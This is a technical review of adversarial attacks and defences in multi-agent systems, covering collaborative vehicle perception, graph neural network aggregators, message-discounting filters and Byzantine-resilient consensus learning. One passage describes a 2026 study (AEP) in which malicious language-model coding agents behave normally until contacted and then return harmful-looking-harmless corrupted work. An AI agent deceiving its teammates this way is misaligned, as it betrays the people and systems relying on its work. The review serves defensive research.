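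Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked V2VNet, a network in which simulated vehicles merge their maps with a graph neural network. The attacker altered one vehicle's map within a bound of 0.1. For each frame, it took one gradient step, calculating which small change would harm detection most and moving the map in that direction. The researchers also studied an attacker that starts from the previous frame's alteration, which helps because a road scene changes little between frames.

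The experiments compared several merging rules, including a mean, a median and a soft median, in groups of two, four and six vehicles. The table shows detection precision, out of 100, for the mean and the median with four vehicles.

| Merging rule, four vehicles | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.93 | 52.31 | 37.62 |
| Median | 87.12 | 67.70 | 19.42 |

The median halved the precision lost to attacks but lowered precision by 2.8 points when there was no attack. If every frame counted equally towards precision, the median would be the better choice once more than about 15% of frames were under attack. A designer might accept the reduction even if attacks were rarer, because an attacker can wait for the frame in which a missed car is most dangerous.

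Group size matters for both rules. With two vehicles, one map is honest and one is false, so the median has no honest majority to rely on. Tu and colleagues found that the attack grew weaker as the number of honest vehicles increased, so any defence has less damage to prevent in a larger group.

Precision with the mean fell by more than 37 points, even though averaging three or four maps reduces a change of 0.1 in one of them to 0.033 or 0.025. The detector is evidently very sensitive to tiny changes in certain directions, and the constant L in the section on proofs measures this sensitivity. The median can change more than the mean in a single coordinate, by up to the full 0.1, if the malicious vehicle's value is in the middle and the honest values on either side are far enough away. The median probably did better because the malicious value is in the middle in only some of the coordinates,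 and because it has little room to move where the honest maps agree.

### What one weak attack leaves unknown

Tu and colleagues define a white-box attacker but don't explicitly say that they recomputed the attack for the median. If they reused an attack computed for the mean, 67.70 could overstate how well the median protects the vehicles.

An attack computed through the median could also be weak, because the attacker gets no gradient in coordinates where its value isn't the median, just as a sender gets no error signal there in training. Suppose the two honest values in a coordinate are 1.0 and 1.2, and the malicious vehicle's unaltered value is 1.25. The median is 1.2, and small changes to 1.25 don't affect it, so the gradient is zero. But the attacker can lower its value to 1.15, which is within the bound of 0.1, and the median then falls to 1.15. A single gradient step would miss this.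 With three similar vehicles, the malicious value isn't the median in about two thirds of the coordinates, so most of the message would get no gradient.

A stronger test would let the attacker take many steps and use a smooth approximation of the median to search for an alteration, then measure the damage with the real median. One step per frame is reasonable for an attacker that must keep up with traffic, but it poorly represents one with a copy of the network and time to prepare.

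The bound also kept the experiment from testing the median's main advantage, its resistance to huge false values. The vehicles only detected objects and didn't drive, earn rewards or learn from the results of false messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much a median would protect a team's return. Mitchell and colleagues used agents that do act, with a drop-in median as a baseline for the message filter described in the next section.

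### Collaborative perception since 2021

Later defences for shared feature maps have mostly taken other approaches. Tu and colleagues turned to adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked messages, according to the survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023). *Among Us* (2023) argues that adversarial training adds computation and fails to generalize. Its method selects collaborators whose messages agree with the receiver's own detections, assuming that false messages cause large disagreements. *CP-Guard+* and *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) try to identify malicious maps and exclude them before merging. No later study seems to have repeated the median experiment with a stronger attack.

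*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that shifts an object's position in the scene and sends the features that would result. The attack succeeded in 94.0% of cases against V2VNet and 93.3% against CoBEVT, which merges maps with a transformer, so attention gave almost no extra protection. The false features look normal because only their location is wrong. A detector called MADE caught only 7% to 9% of the attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases, which is little better than chance.

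Taking the median in each cell could remove such a false car if most vehicles can clearly see that the cell is empty. If only a few can see it, there would be too few honest values for the median to work, as with the scout's report.

### Graph networks that train with robust aggregators

More evidence comes from graph neural networks, which often classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers by topic. Each node merges vectors from its neighbours, usually for two rounds. Attackers usually add or delete links, and a false link adds an unwanted sender to a node's inputs. In Cora ML, a standard citation graph, the average node has about four neighbours, close to the size of the small teams in this field.

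Geisler and colleagues trained such networks with several aggregators. The networks in the table also used graph diffusion, which links each node to more of the nodes near it. The robustness score adds up, over many attack sizes, the share of nodes that the network provably classifies correctly despite link changes. The score has no fixed maximum that matters here, so only comparisons between scores are meaningful.

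| Aggregator, on Cora ML | Accuracy, no attack | Robustness score, links added or deleted | Robustness score, links added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 83.5% | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1% | 2.38 | 0.32 |
| Medoid | 72.4% | 4.05 | 0.51 |
| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 82.3% | 4.31 | 0.52 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.5 | 79.5% | 5.07 | 0.60 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 77.0% | 5.60 | 0.66 |

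The median lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, about as much as it did for the vehicles, and improved the score only a little. The soft medoid at T = 1 was slightly more robust than the ordinary medoid and almost ten points more accurate. This fits the idea that choosing a single sender makes training harder, but doesn't prove it, because the medoid also discards every other neighbour's vector when the trained network runs, which could lower accuracy too. Training with the soft medoid and then switching to the ordinary one would separate the two effects.

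They found that the soft medoid helped more when a node had more neighbours, so they combined it with graph diffusion, which links each node to more of the graph. They suggest that a robust rule with only a few inputs struggles to tell good ones from bad, and that a few false links can also exceed its breakdown point. The designer of a small team can't fix this in the same way, because they can't create more honest teammates. They also tried estimators designed for long vectors, which missed many of the false links, perhaps because each node had too few inputs. That agrees with the earlier conclusion that spectral filtering suits large groups.

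An attacker who adds a false link chooses which node's vector to bring in, but can't write an arbitrary vector as a malicious teammate could. Changing a node's own features is closer to what a malicious sender does. Against that kind of attack, the networks that were more robust to false links were less robust than an ordinary graph network, although another setting of the method was more robust than the ordinary network. The good results for links therefore can't be assumed to hold for messages.

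*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports a similar gain for the soft median. The attacker could change a number of links equal to 10% of those in Cora ML. Under the strongest of the paper's attacks on the network with graph diffusion, accuracy was 67.4% with the ordinary weighted mean and 75.2% with the soft median. Without an attack, accuracy was 1.8 points lower with the soft median. But these were transfer attacks, computed on an undefended network and then applied to the defended ones. The paper warns that the soft median, like most defences, can give a false sense of robustness.

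### Attacks adapted to the defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tested that warning on seven well-known defences, including the soft median. They designed an adaptive attack for each defence, meaning one that takes the defence into account. They also tuned the defences' settings so that a poor choice wouldn't make a good defence look weak.

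Their attack on the soft median had to deal with missing gradients. In the original network, each node keeps only its 64 strongest links and measures distances only to those neighbours, so a link that doesn't yet exist has no gradient. During the search, they dropped this filter and measured distances to all nodes. They also started from an alteration that already worked well against an undefended network. They then measured the damage on the complete defence. A similar procedure would suit the median in V2VNet.

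Across the seven defences, a robustness score covering many attack sizes was on average about 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under transferred attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network under the strongest attacks. The soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than in its original evaluation, even though that evaluation had included some attacks computed directly on the defended network.

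The ranking of the defences also changed with the dataset, and the two datasets in the main tests were small graphs of papers and citations. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that their limits are probably looser for the defences than for the undefended network, which many researchers have attacked before. The soft median's remaining advantage could therefore shrink further under stronger attacks.

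Deleting links was unusually effective against the soft median and two of the other defences. In a team, deleting a link corresponds to blocking an honest message instead of sending a false one. If one of five senders is malicious and the attacker can also block three honest messages, the receiver gets one honest value and one false one. Blocking a single message can do harm when the receiver depends on a fact that only three teammates witnessed. If one of them lies and the attacker blocks another, only one honest report is left, and a receiver that needs two won't act on it.

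The problem persists in more recent work. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes it to defences that rely on a specific property of false links, such as low similarity between the nodes they join. An attacker can easily avoid that property. The soft median gives less weight to vectors far from the coordinate-wise median, so an adapted attacker would choose links to nodes whose vectors are close to that median. A malicious teammate has more freedom, because it can write such a vector itself.

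## Experiments that discount doubtful messages

A median treats every message alike, regardless of where the sender is. But a receiver can use its own observation, and its teammates' positions if it knows them, to estimate how likely each message is to be true. It can then multiply the message by this estimate, called the discount weight. Two studies tested such weights on teams of acting agents. In one, the receiver computes the weights from how consistent the messages are with each other, and in the other, a trained network produces them.

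### Three explanations for a message

Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that agents standing close together see overlapping parts of the world, so their honest messages should be related. Each message describes the sender's observation by a set of learned features, with a mean and a standard deviation for each. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary over space, learns from honest agents how strongly the features at two positions should correlate. The receiver then compares three hypotheses about each sender:

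- Truth: the features correlate with those of nearby agents as the model predicts.
- Plausible lie: the features describe a scene that could occur, but one unrelated to the sender's surroundings.
- Implausible lie: the features can take any values, including ones that no honest agent would send.

Suppose a message is a single exact number, honest numbers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver's own number is 1. A teammate stands so close that an honest message from it should have a correlation of 0.9 with the receiver's number. If the teammate is honest, its number should be near 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If it tells a plausible lie, its number should be near 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Before reading the message, the receiver puts the chance of honesty at 90%. By Bayes' theorem, a message of 0.8 raises that chance to 97%, and a message of −0.8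 lowers it to about 1%.

If the teammate is too far away for any correlation, an honest sender and a plausible liar are equally likely to send either number, so the chance that the sender is honest stays at 90%. A lone scout far from the others therefore keeps the influence it would lose under a median, but a lone liar keeps its influence too. The implausible-lie hypothesis matters most in this case. Without it, a distant teammate could send 50 and still get a weight of 0.9, because 50 is equally unlikely under the other two hypotheses.

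With several senders, the receiver has to judge them together:

1. It lists combinations of hypotheses, one hypothesis for each agent in range, up to some maximum number of liars. Six agents with at most one liar give 13 combinations, and eight agents with up to three liars give 577.
2. For each combination, it estimates how well the messages fit what the combination predicts, and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability.
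3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. A sender's discount weight is the total probability of the combinations in which that sender is honest.

The merged vector is a weighted sum of the messages. The weights needn't add up to 1, so discounting one message doesn't increase the weights of the others, as it would under softmax attention. If every weight is 1, the result is the same as without the filter.

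### Six agents looking at one picture

In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9 × 9 patch of a 32 × 32 picture and had to decide whether the whole picture showed an aeroplane or a car. Mitchell and colleagues trained the team without weights, then tuned the filter so that honest agents got an average weight of 0.9. In the tests with an attacker, one of the six agents passed its honest message through a small network trained to raise the other agents' loss. The loss was 0.508 with no attacker and no weights. The table shows how far each type of attacker raised it.

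| Attacker | Increase in loss, no weights | Share of the increase removed by the weights | Increase left | Accuracy with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4.7% | 33% | 3.1% | 74.6% |
| Naive | 578% | 99.7% | 1.7% | 75.2% |
| Cautious | 61.8% | 97.5% | 1.5% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | 34.2% | 15% | 29% | 63.5% |

With no attacker, accuracy was 75.0% without weights and 76.2% with them, so the weights did not reduce accuracy. The naive attacker reduced the accuracy of the team without weights to 50.2%, about the level of guessing.

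The 15% in the last row makes the filter look weaker than it is. The omniscient attacker learned to get past the weights, and Mitchell and colleagues then measured its damage with the weights switched off. Having limited itself to messages that the filter would accept, it did far less harm to an unprotected team than the naive attacker did. The fairer comparison is between the most harmful attack in each case, which raised the loss by 578% without weights and by 29% with them. (The paper's discussion gives 678% for the unprotected team, which seems to be the total loss as a share of the baseline instead of the increase.)

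Tests of two simpler filters show that much of this robustness comes from comparing messages with one another. One filter gave a weight of 0 to any message above a certain length and 1 to the rest. The cautious attacker kept its messages below the cutoff, so they always got a weight of 1, and it cut accuracy to 56.3%. The other filter checked whether each message was plausible by itself. An attacker that knew this filter raised the loss by 0.312, about twice the 0.148 increase that the omniscient attacker caused against the full method.

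The receiver also has to assume a maximum number of liars. The next table gives accuracy for eight agents facing cautious attackers.

| Actual liars | Receiver assumes at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

Assuming too many liars lowers accuracy by about two points, while assuming too few lowers it almost to the level of guessing. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume a high maximum number of liars, although the number of combinations grows quickly for large groups.

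### Covering a grid with weights, a median or no messages

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Six agents had to visit every free cell of a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles, and each could hear teammates within 16 cells. In some tests, one agent was self-interested and tried to cover as many cells as possible itself, as in earlier experiments by Blumenkamp and Prorok.

The table shows the percentage of free cells covered after 58 steps, averaged over 100 episodes. A perfect team of six would finish in that time. The standard deviations of the totals are 7 to 11 points, so small differences mean little.

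| Team and merging rule | All agents | Each honest agent | Self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, no weights | 71.9 | 12.0 | – |
| All honest, discount weights | 70.4 | 11.7 | – |
| All honest, median | 50.9 | 8.5 | – |
| All honest, no communication | 45.9 | 7.6 | – |
| Attacker trained without weights, no weights | 44.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Same attacker, discount weights | 64.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
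| Attacker trained against the median, median | 55.9 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Attacker trained against the weights, discount weights | 56.5 | 8.3 | 15.1 |

With no attacker, the weights barely reduced performance, while the median removed most of the benefit of communicating. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the median filters out most of the honest messages along with the false ones. This explanation fits the scout problem, because each agent reports on cells that few others have seen.

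Their median was also at a disadvantage because they swapped it into a policy trained with a sum, so neither the encoder nor the policy could adapt to it. When all agents in range hear one another, the sum divides each message by the number of agents. If the median used these divided messages, as the formula suggests, its output would have been about a sixth of the size the policy was trained on. The vehicle detector in the previous section lost only 2.8 points with a median, so the large loss here probably comes partly from the swap.

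The honest agents did about equally well under discount weights and the median when the attacker had trained against the rule in use. The 64.9 for discount weights comes from an attacker that didn't know about the weights, whereas the attacker in the median test trained with the median in place. When the attacker also trained against the weights, the honest agents covered 8.3% of the grid each, compared with 8.4% for the median. The attacker did little harm under the median, since the honest agents covered 8.5% without one, but the median had already removed most of the benefit of communication. The weights kept that benefit except against an informed attacker.

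Some of the loss in the attack rows is unrelated to messages. With the weights on, the uninformed attacker itself covered 8.6% of the grid, compared with 11.3% for each honest agent. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the team's remaining loss in that test to the attacker's poor search.

### A trained estimate of reliability

ADMAC, the method in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, compares each message with the receiver's own observation and memory. For example, an agent that has searched a cell and found nothing can doubt a message that the target is there.

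Most policies mix the messages inside a neural network, which makes it hard to reduce the effect of just one. In ADMAC, each message instead produces a list of preferences, one number for each possible action, and the receiver adds these lists up:

total = preferences from own memory + w₁ × preferences from message 1 + w₂ × preferences from message 2 + …

Here w₁ and w₂ are discount weights between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the total into the probability of each action. Lowering a message's weight always reduces the probability of the action it favours most.

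Suppose a car prefers advancing to braking by 1. An honest message that reports a hidden vehicle favours braking by 3, so the total favours braking by 2 and the car brakes with 88% probability. If a malicious message then favours advancing by 4, the probability of braking falls to 12%. Giving the malicious message a weight of 0.1 raises the probability to 83%.

The weights come from a second network, the reliability estimator, which takes in the receiver's memory, its observation and one message. To train it, ADMAC's designers first trained the team without attacks and then recorded about 300,000 labelled examples, in many of which they replaced the message with random numbers or a gradient-based attack. A message is labelled reliable if its preference for the best action is above its average preference over all actions, where the best action is the one the team would most likely have chosen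 without interference. Honest messages can therefore be labelled unreliable and false ones reliable.

When there are more than two actions, this definition can count a message as reliable even if it favours the wrong action. Suppose a message gives preferences of 5, 4 and 0 to three actions, and the second is best. The second action's preference is above the average of 3, so the message counts as reliable, although it favours the first action. Even a perfect estimator would give it full weight.

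### Tests with five agents

The designers tested ADMAC with five agents in three tasks, and measured the number of steps that the team needed to finish:

- In Food Collector, agents look for food that matches their own identity and broadcast the coordinates of any food that belongs to someone else.
- In Predator Prey, agents search a 10 × 10 grid for a fixed target, and each sees only the cells around it.
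- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it has to guide the others there.

An attacker changed each message with a certain probability, in one of four ways. It added random noise, picked the most harmful of ten random messages, or followed the gradient for one step or five. All of these except the noise were designed to make the receivers less likely to choose the best action. ADMAC's estimator had trained on different attacks, so the tests also showed whether it worked on attacks it hadn't seen.

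The baseline was TarMAC, which has no defence. Its attention weights measure how relevant a message looks to the receiver, and its training does not reward discounting unreliable ones. Adversarial training helped under strong attacks but did slightly worse than TarMAC when there was no attack. ADMAC had the best overall results. In Predator Prey it also beat TarMAC when there was no attack, which its designers attribute to the summed preferences.

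The fourth method, from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, was certified voting over small samples of messages. It gave some protection but did badly without an attack, because the consensus discards information that only one teammate has. It also suits a team of five poorly. Each agent receives four messages, and the guarantee holds only if fewer than half of them, so at most one, are false. With that limit, the method's rule for choosing the sample size gives a size of one, so each vote is based on a single message. If the attacker changes 30% of messages independently, at least two of the four are false in about 35% of steps, and the guarantee doesn't apply in those steps.

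An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, used the same 30%. Summing the preferences without weights gave a little protection in some cases, but most of ADMAC's protection came from the estimator. An artificial estimator that always matched the labels did better than the trained one, and the gap was smaller where the trained estimator classified messages more accurately. A better estimator could therefore improve ADMAC further, though no real estimator can match every label.

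ADMAC's designers acknowledge that the method becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, because the receiver has nothing to check them against. Treasure Hunt comes close to this case because only one agent knows where each treasure is. It was also the task in which messages mattered most. The estimator can still reject messages that look unlike any honest message, but it cannot reject a false treasure location sent in the usual format.

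### What the receiver has to know

The Gaussian process filter needs the relative position of every teammate in range, overlapping observations, and an upper limit on the number of liars. It needs no examples of attacks, since Mitchell and colleagues assume that nobody can predict the attacker's behaviour. ADMAC needs neither positions nor a limit on the number of liars, but it needs examples of attacks for training and a fixed list of actions.

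ADMAC and the Gaussian process filter fail in different cases. ADMAC evaluates each message separately, so if two teammates standing side by side send contradictory reports about a room the receiver hasn't visited, both may keep a high weight. The Gaussian process filter would detect the contradiction, but it ignores everything before the current step, so it can't use the receiver's memory of having searched a room. A designer could combine the two, but that would add computation at every step.

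The Gaussian process filter also depends on knowing teammates' true positions. If teammates report their own positions, a liar could claim to be far from everyone else, where no honest message can contradict it. The liar's weight would then stay near its starting value. The receiver could prevent this by measuring teammates' positions with its own sensors.

### No fixed limit on a sender's influence

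Discount weights protect the team only to the extent that the receiver judges messages accurately, so a malicious message that looks honest keeps almost its full effect. A weight cap limits a sender's influence even when the receiver misjudges the sender.

A low weight doesn't cap a message's influence in ADMAC either. In the example with the car, a malicious message with a preference of 40 for advancing, instead of 4, would have the same effect at a weight of 0.1 as the original message at full weight. The message's numbers stay between −1 and 1, but nothing limits how strongly the trained network reacts to them. Clipping each list of preferences to a length of R would add a limit. Because one sender's message doesn't affect the weights of the others, each sender could then change the total by at most 2R, however wrong the estimator was.

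In the Gaussian process filter, very large messages are less of a threat because their weight falls much faster than their size grows. An attacker has more to gain from lowering the weights of honest teammates. Suppose a scout and a liar stand next to each other and send contradictory messages, while the receiver is too far away to judge. If the receiver assumes at most one liar, it can't tell which of them is lying, so it gives each a weight of about 0.5, and the liar halves the scout's influence without having to be more convincing.

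Mitchell and colleagues argue that a filter that leaves honest teams unharmed cannot catch every attacker, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They therefore measure a filter by the damage the strongest undetected attack can do. By that measure, their filter limited the loss of coverage to 21%, compared with 37% without it.

This measurement is missing for ADMAC. Its designers don't state whether the gradient attacks accounted for the reliability estimator. If they didn't, the attacks are closer to Mitchell's naive attacker than to the omniscient one. The tests of graph network defences in the previous section suggest that an attack designed for ADMAC would do more damage. Such an attacker would need to know or guess what the receiver has seen, which an attack on a median doesn't require.

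### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly left these two methods out of their comparisons. Ma and colleagues, for example, tested neither. ADMAC's designers didn't test the message repair of Xue and colleagues, which they called impractical because a useful message contains information that the receiver can't reconstruct. The white-box attacks of Standen and colleagues target two communication methods that don't use discounting. Their attack picks the messages whose changes would most affect the victim's action scores. Against a team that uses discount weights, it would probably pick the most trusted teammates.

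More recent work builds up trust over time, an extension that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed but not tested. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots that must agree on a common value give every transmission a trust score α between 0 and 1, where 1/2 means no information. The receiver sums α − 1/2 over all past steps and uses the total to decide whom to trust. Many weak hints can therefore produce a clear judgement. After 50 steps, a sender with an average score of 0.6 has a total of 5, and one with an average of 0.4 has −5. But a liar could build up trust with honest messages and lie when it would do the most damage. If it scores 0.8 on each of nine honest messages and then 0.1 on a lie, its total is still 2.3.

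*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) also judges agents by their behaviour over a whole run. The agents are traffic lights in a simulated city, and each light attends to a changing set of neighbours. A detector looks for unusual patterns in each light's actions and its attention to others. The team can then cut all communication with the lights it flags, in effect giving each light a discount weight of either 0 or 1.

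Murimi scores detectors by the chance that they rate a compromised light as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. With 10% of the lights compromised, the combined detector scored 0.843 on a grid of 25 lights when the attacker inverted the queue data that the compromised lights received. On a grid of 100 lights, a version of it scored 0.982 when compromised lights repeated a single action or acted together. These conditions favoured the detector because the attackers didn't write false messages or try to avoid detection, and the detector was given the number of lights to flag. The score for the small grid also depends on very few cases, since 10% of 25 lights is only two or three.

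Avoiding a bad teammate can work better than filtering its messages. *AEP* (2026) tested this on teams of language-model agents that write code together and choose whom to contact. Malicious agents behaved normally until contacted, then returned corrupted work that looked harmless. When 40% of the agents were malicious, the normalized drop in task score was 0.035 for AEP, whose agents learn to avoid unreliable partners, and 0.350 and 1.000 for two other systems that checked messages with a separate safety model. By the late stage of the runs, AEP's agents had stopped contacting malicious ones. These agents exchange text and can choose new partners, whereas a car at a junction has to deal with whichever cars are there.

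*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite of discounting by giving more weight to observations that differ from the receiver's own, because those add the most information. It computes the weights with a softmax over the negative cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Among five senders, a malicious message pointing in the opposite direction to the receiver's own could therefore get up to 65% of the weight, if the other four matched the receiver's exactly. The rule favours a lone sender who has seen something the others missed, whom a median would ignore, but it would favour a lone sender of false messages just as much.

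## Experiments in which agents share model parameters

In networked reinforcement learning, agents exchange model weights while they learn, instead of sending messages while they act. The trimmed mean was first used in multi-agent reinforcement learning in this setting.

Most of these systems use an actor-critic method. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the agent uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In one common setup, all agents act in the same environment and see its full state, but each receives a private reward, and the team tries to maximize the average. No agent can compute that average alone, so each trains a critic and a model of the team's reward on its own reward, sends the parameters of both to its neighbours, and replaces its parameters with an average of its own and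 those it receives. In another setup, each agent trains in its own copy of the environment and shares parameters to learn faster.

### An agent that refuses to average

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one malicious agent can make the whole network maximize that agent's reward. The malicious agent trains on its own reward, sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours and skips the averaging step, and it doesn't need to send extreme numbers.

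Suppose three honest agents hold 0 for some parameter and the malicious one always holds 1. If the honest agents average all four values in every round, they hold 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.94 after ten. Learning from their own rewards pulls their values back, but the learning rate must shrink toward zero for the method to converge, while the weight on neighbours' values stays the same. The honest agents therefore end up with the malicious agent's parameters.

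Control engineers already had a robust method for getting agents in a network to agree on a number. Each agent drops up to f received values above its own and up to f below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

But if agents drop too many values, two groups could settle on different answers, each treating the other's values as outliers. The proofs therefore require a (2f + 1)-robust network, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside it. That agent drops at most 2f values, so it still uses at least one from outside its group. Even if every agent is linked to every other, the condition requires at least 4f + 1 agents, which is five for one malicious agent and nine for two.

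### How trimming can drift out of range

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example showing that trimming each parameter separately can fail. There are two equally likely states, s = 0 and s = 1. Honest agents 1, 2 and 3 receive a reward of i − 4s, where i is the agent's number, so the team average is 2 in state 0 and −2 in state 1. Each agent models this average as an intercept plus a slope times s. A malicious fourth agent always sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10. In the simulation, the agents' estimate for state 0 rose above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives there.

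The false intercept is always the highest of the four and the false slope always the lowest, so trimming removes both. But trimming also removes the lowest honest intercept and the highest honest slope, which pushes the intercept up and the slope down in every round. For small learning steps, the estimates settle at an intercept of 3.5 and a slope of −6, although every honest agent would learn a slope of −4 by itself. Each merge stays within the range of the honest values at that moment, as the range proof guarantees, but the honest values drift. The robustness condition requires at least five agents, but adding a fourth honest agent with a reward of 4 − 4s still leaves the intercept 1.5 too high.

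The remedy relies on the fact that, in a linear model, a learning step moves the parameters only along the feature vector, here (1, s), by an amount proportional to the agent's prediction error. A receiver can therefore use each neighbour's parameters to estimate that neighbour's prediction error in the current state, and trim these estimates instead of the parameters. A malicious agent still sends a whole vector, but only one number derived from it affects the result. In the example, dropping the highest and lowest of the four errors gives estimates of 2.5 and −2.5. Both are wrong by 0.5 but lie within the range of the honest rewards.

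Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a common bounded value if there are at most f malicious agents and the network is (2f + 1)-robust. The honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum, provided that the malicious agents' behaviour eventually stops changing. The proof covers only linear models. In their version for neural networks, agents trim the hidden layers parameter by parameter and use the new method only in the last layer, so the hidden layers could still drift.

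### Attacks on the average and the median

Bhowmick and colleagues trained eight agents, each in its own environment, to control a simulated running robot or to balance a pole. The agents shared both actor and critic parameters. The attacker altered what agent 6 sent in order to harm agent 0. It trained a virtual agent on a harmful policy and tried to move agent 0's parameters a small step toward the virtual agent's at every merge. The attacker knew the aggregator, the networks and the values that agent 0's other neighbours sent.

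Agent 0 merged its own vector with those of agents 5 and 6. Suppose that in one coordinate agent 0 holds 1.0, agent 5 sends 1.2, and the attacker wants the result to be 1.4. If agent 0 takes the average, the attacker sends 3 × 1.4 − (1.0 + 1.2) = 2.0. If agent 0 takes the median, the false value must itself be the median, so it has to lie between 1.0 and 1.2. The attacker can then move agent 0 only toward agent 5's value, and no farther. If the virtual agent's parameter is below 1.0, the attacker can't move agent 0 toward it. The attack on the median therefore adjusts the step size separately in each coordinate.

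The paper gives the results as learning curves, without a table of numbers. With no attack, agents using the soft medoid earned the highest average reward, ahead of agents using the average, the median or the medoid and agents that shared nothing. Each of the two attacks badly hurt the rule it was designed for, and the attack on the average was the stronger. The medoid also lost reward under attack, while the soft medoid did best under both attacks.

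Neither attack was designed to defeat the soft medoid, which weakens the evidence from its lead. Bhowmick and colleagues leave such an attack to future work. The network was also very sparse, and four of the eight agents merged only two vectors, their own and one neighbour's. With two vectors the median and the soft medoid both equal the average, so those four agents got the same result from all three rules. Three agents, including two of those four, had no connection to the attacked part of the network, so the whole group's average reward understated the damage. The paper therefore also plots the five connected agents separately.

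They also offer a proof that, without an attacker, merging with the medoid never increases the combined error of the team's critics, but this can't be true in general. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0 and three agents hold 0, 1 and 1. The medoid is 1, so all three agents end up with 1 and the sum of squared errors rises from 2 to 3. The claim would hold if each agent's vector had the same total weight across all receivers, but in this example the correct value gets no weight.

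### What trimming does to the team average

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticize trimming for causing this kind of imbalance. Each agent chooses which values to drop, so one agent may use the value of another that drops its own. Suppose five honest agents, all linked, hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and use the engineers' rule with f = 1. The agent holding 10 uses the 2, but the agent holding 2 drops the 10. After one round the agents hold 2.5, 3, 3, 3 and 4.75, and their average has fallen from 4 to 3.25 without any attack.

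They also object that false values inside the accepted range survive trimming and keep biasing the result. Because of both problems, the existing proofs show only that agents end up near the solution they would reach without an attack, and how near is generally hard to work out. Checking whether a large network is (2f + 1)-robust is also coNP-complete, and no efficient method is known.

### Cross-checking over two hops

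Lee and Panagou point to a 2024 result that exact learning is generally impossible when agents themselves may be malicious. They therefore assume that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter or block up to k transmissions per step. Their method works as follows:

1. Every agent sends its parameters to its neighbours.
2. Every agent relays the parameters it received to all its neighbours.
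3. Each receiver collects the copies of a given agent's parameters, one per relaying neighbour, and accepts them only if enough copies are identical.
4. The receiver averages the accepted parameters with its own.

Suppose two agents are connected by p separate paths of one or two links, each carrying a copy of the sender's parameters, and an attacker can falsify at most k copies. At least p − k copies arrive intact, so an agent accepts parameters only if it receives at least p − k matching copies. If p is at least 2k + 1, the k false copies are too few to be accepted. Any two agents must also share either at least p paths or at most p − 2k − 1, because with a number in between, the attacker could make one agent accept the other's parameters without the reverse happening. When both conditions hold, agents accept only genuine parameters and every exchange goes both ways. For linear models,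 the agents provably converge to the same result as without an attack.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) presents a related method for agents that learn a table of action values. It allows for k attacked links in each of the two rounds, with messages corrupted in both directions. After the first round, up to 2k agents may hold a false value, and the attacker can forge k more copies during relaying. A receiver therefore needs 3k + 1 matching copies, and the network needs 6k + 1 paths.

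Both papers build suitable networks by linking p central agents to one another and to every other agent. The table shows how many links this requires for ten agents, which could have at most 45.

| Method | Attacked transmissions or links (k) | Matching copies needed | Links | Transmissions per step, plain averaging | Transmissions per step, with relays (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 1 | 2 | 24 | 48 | 354 |
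| Actor-critic | 2 | 3 | 35 | 70 | 600 |
| Table of action values | 1 | 4 | 42 | 84 | 798 |

Other networks might meet the condition with fewer links, and a designer can check any candidate in about n³ operations, where n is the number of agents.

In a test of the table method, ten robots had to complete six tasks in sequence, with a pair of robots assigned to each. One link was under attack in each round. The table method found the best pair for all six tasks, while trimming chose a different pair for four of them. The false value was 10,000, far above the honest starting values of 0 to 50, so trimming would have removed it every time. Trimming's wrong choices therefore probably came from dropping honest values. As the paper defines the costs, only one robot in each pair records a cost for a task, and the other nine robots record zero. Like the lone scout, that robot has a high value that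 its neighbours are likely to drop.

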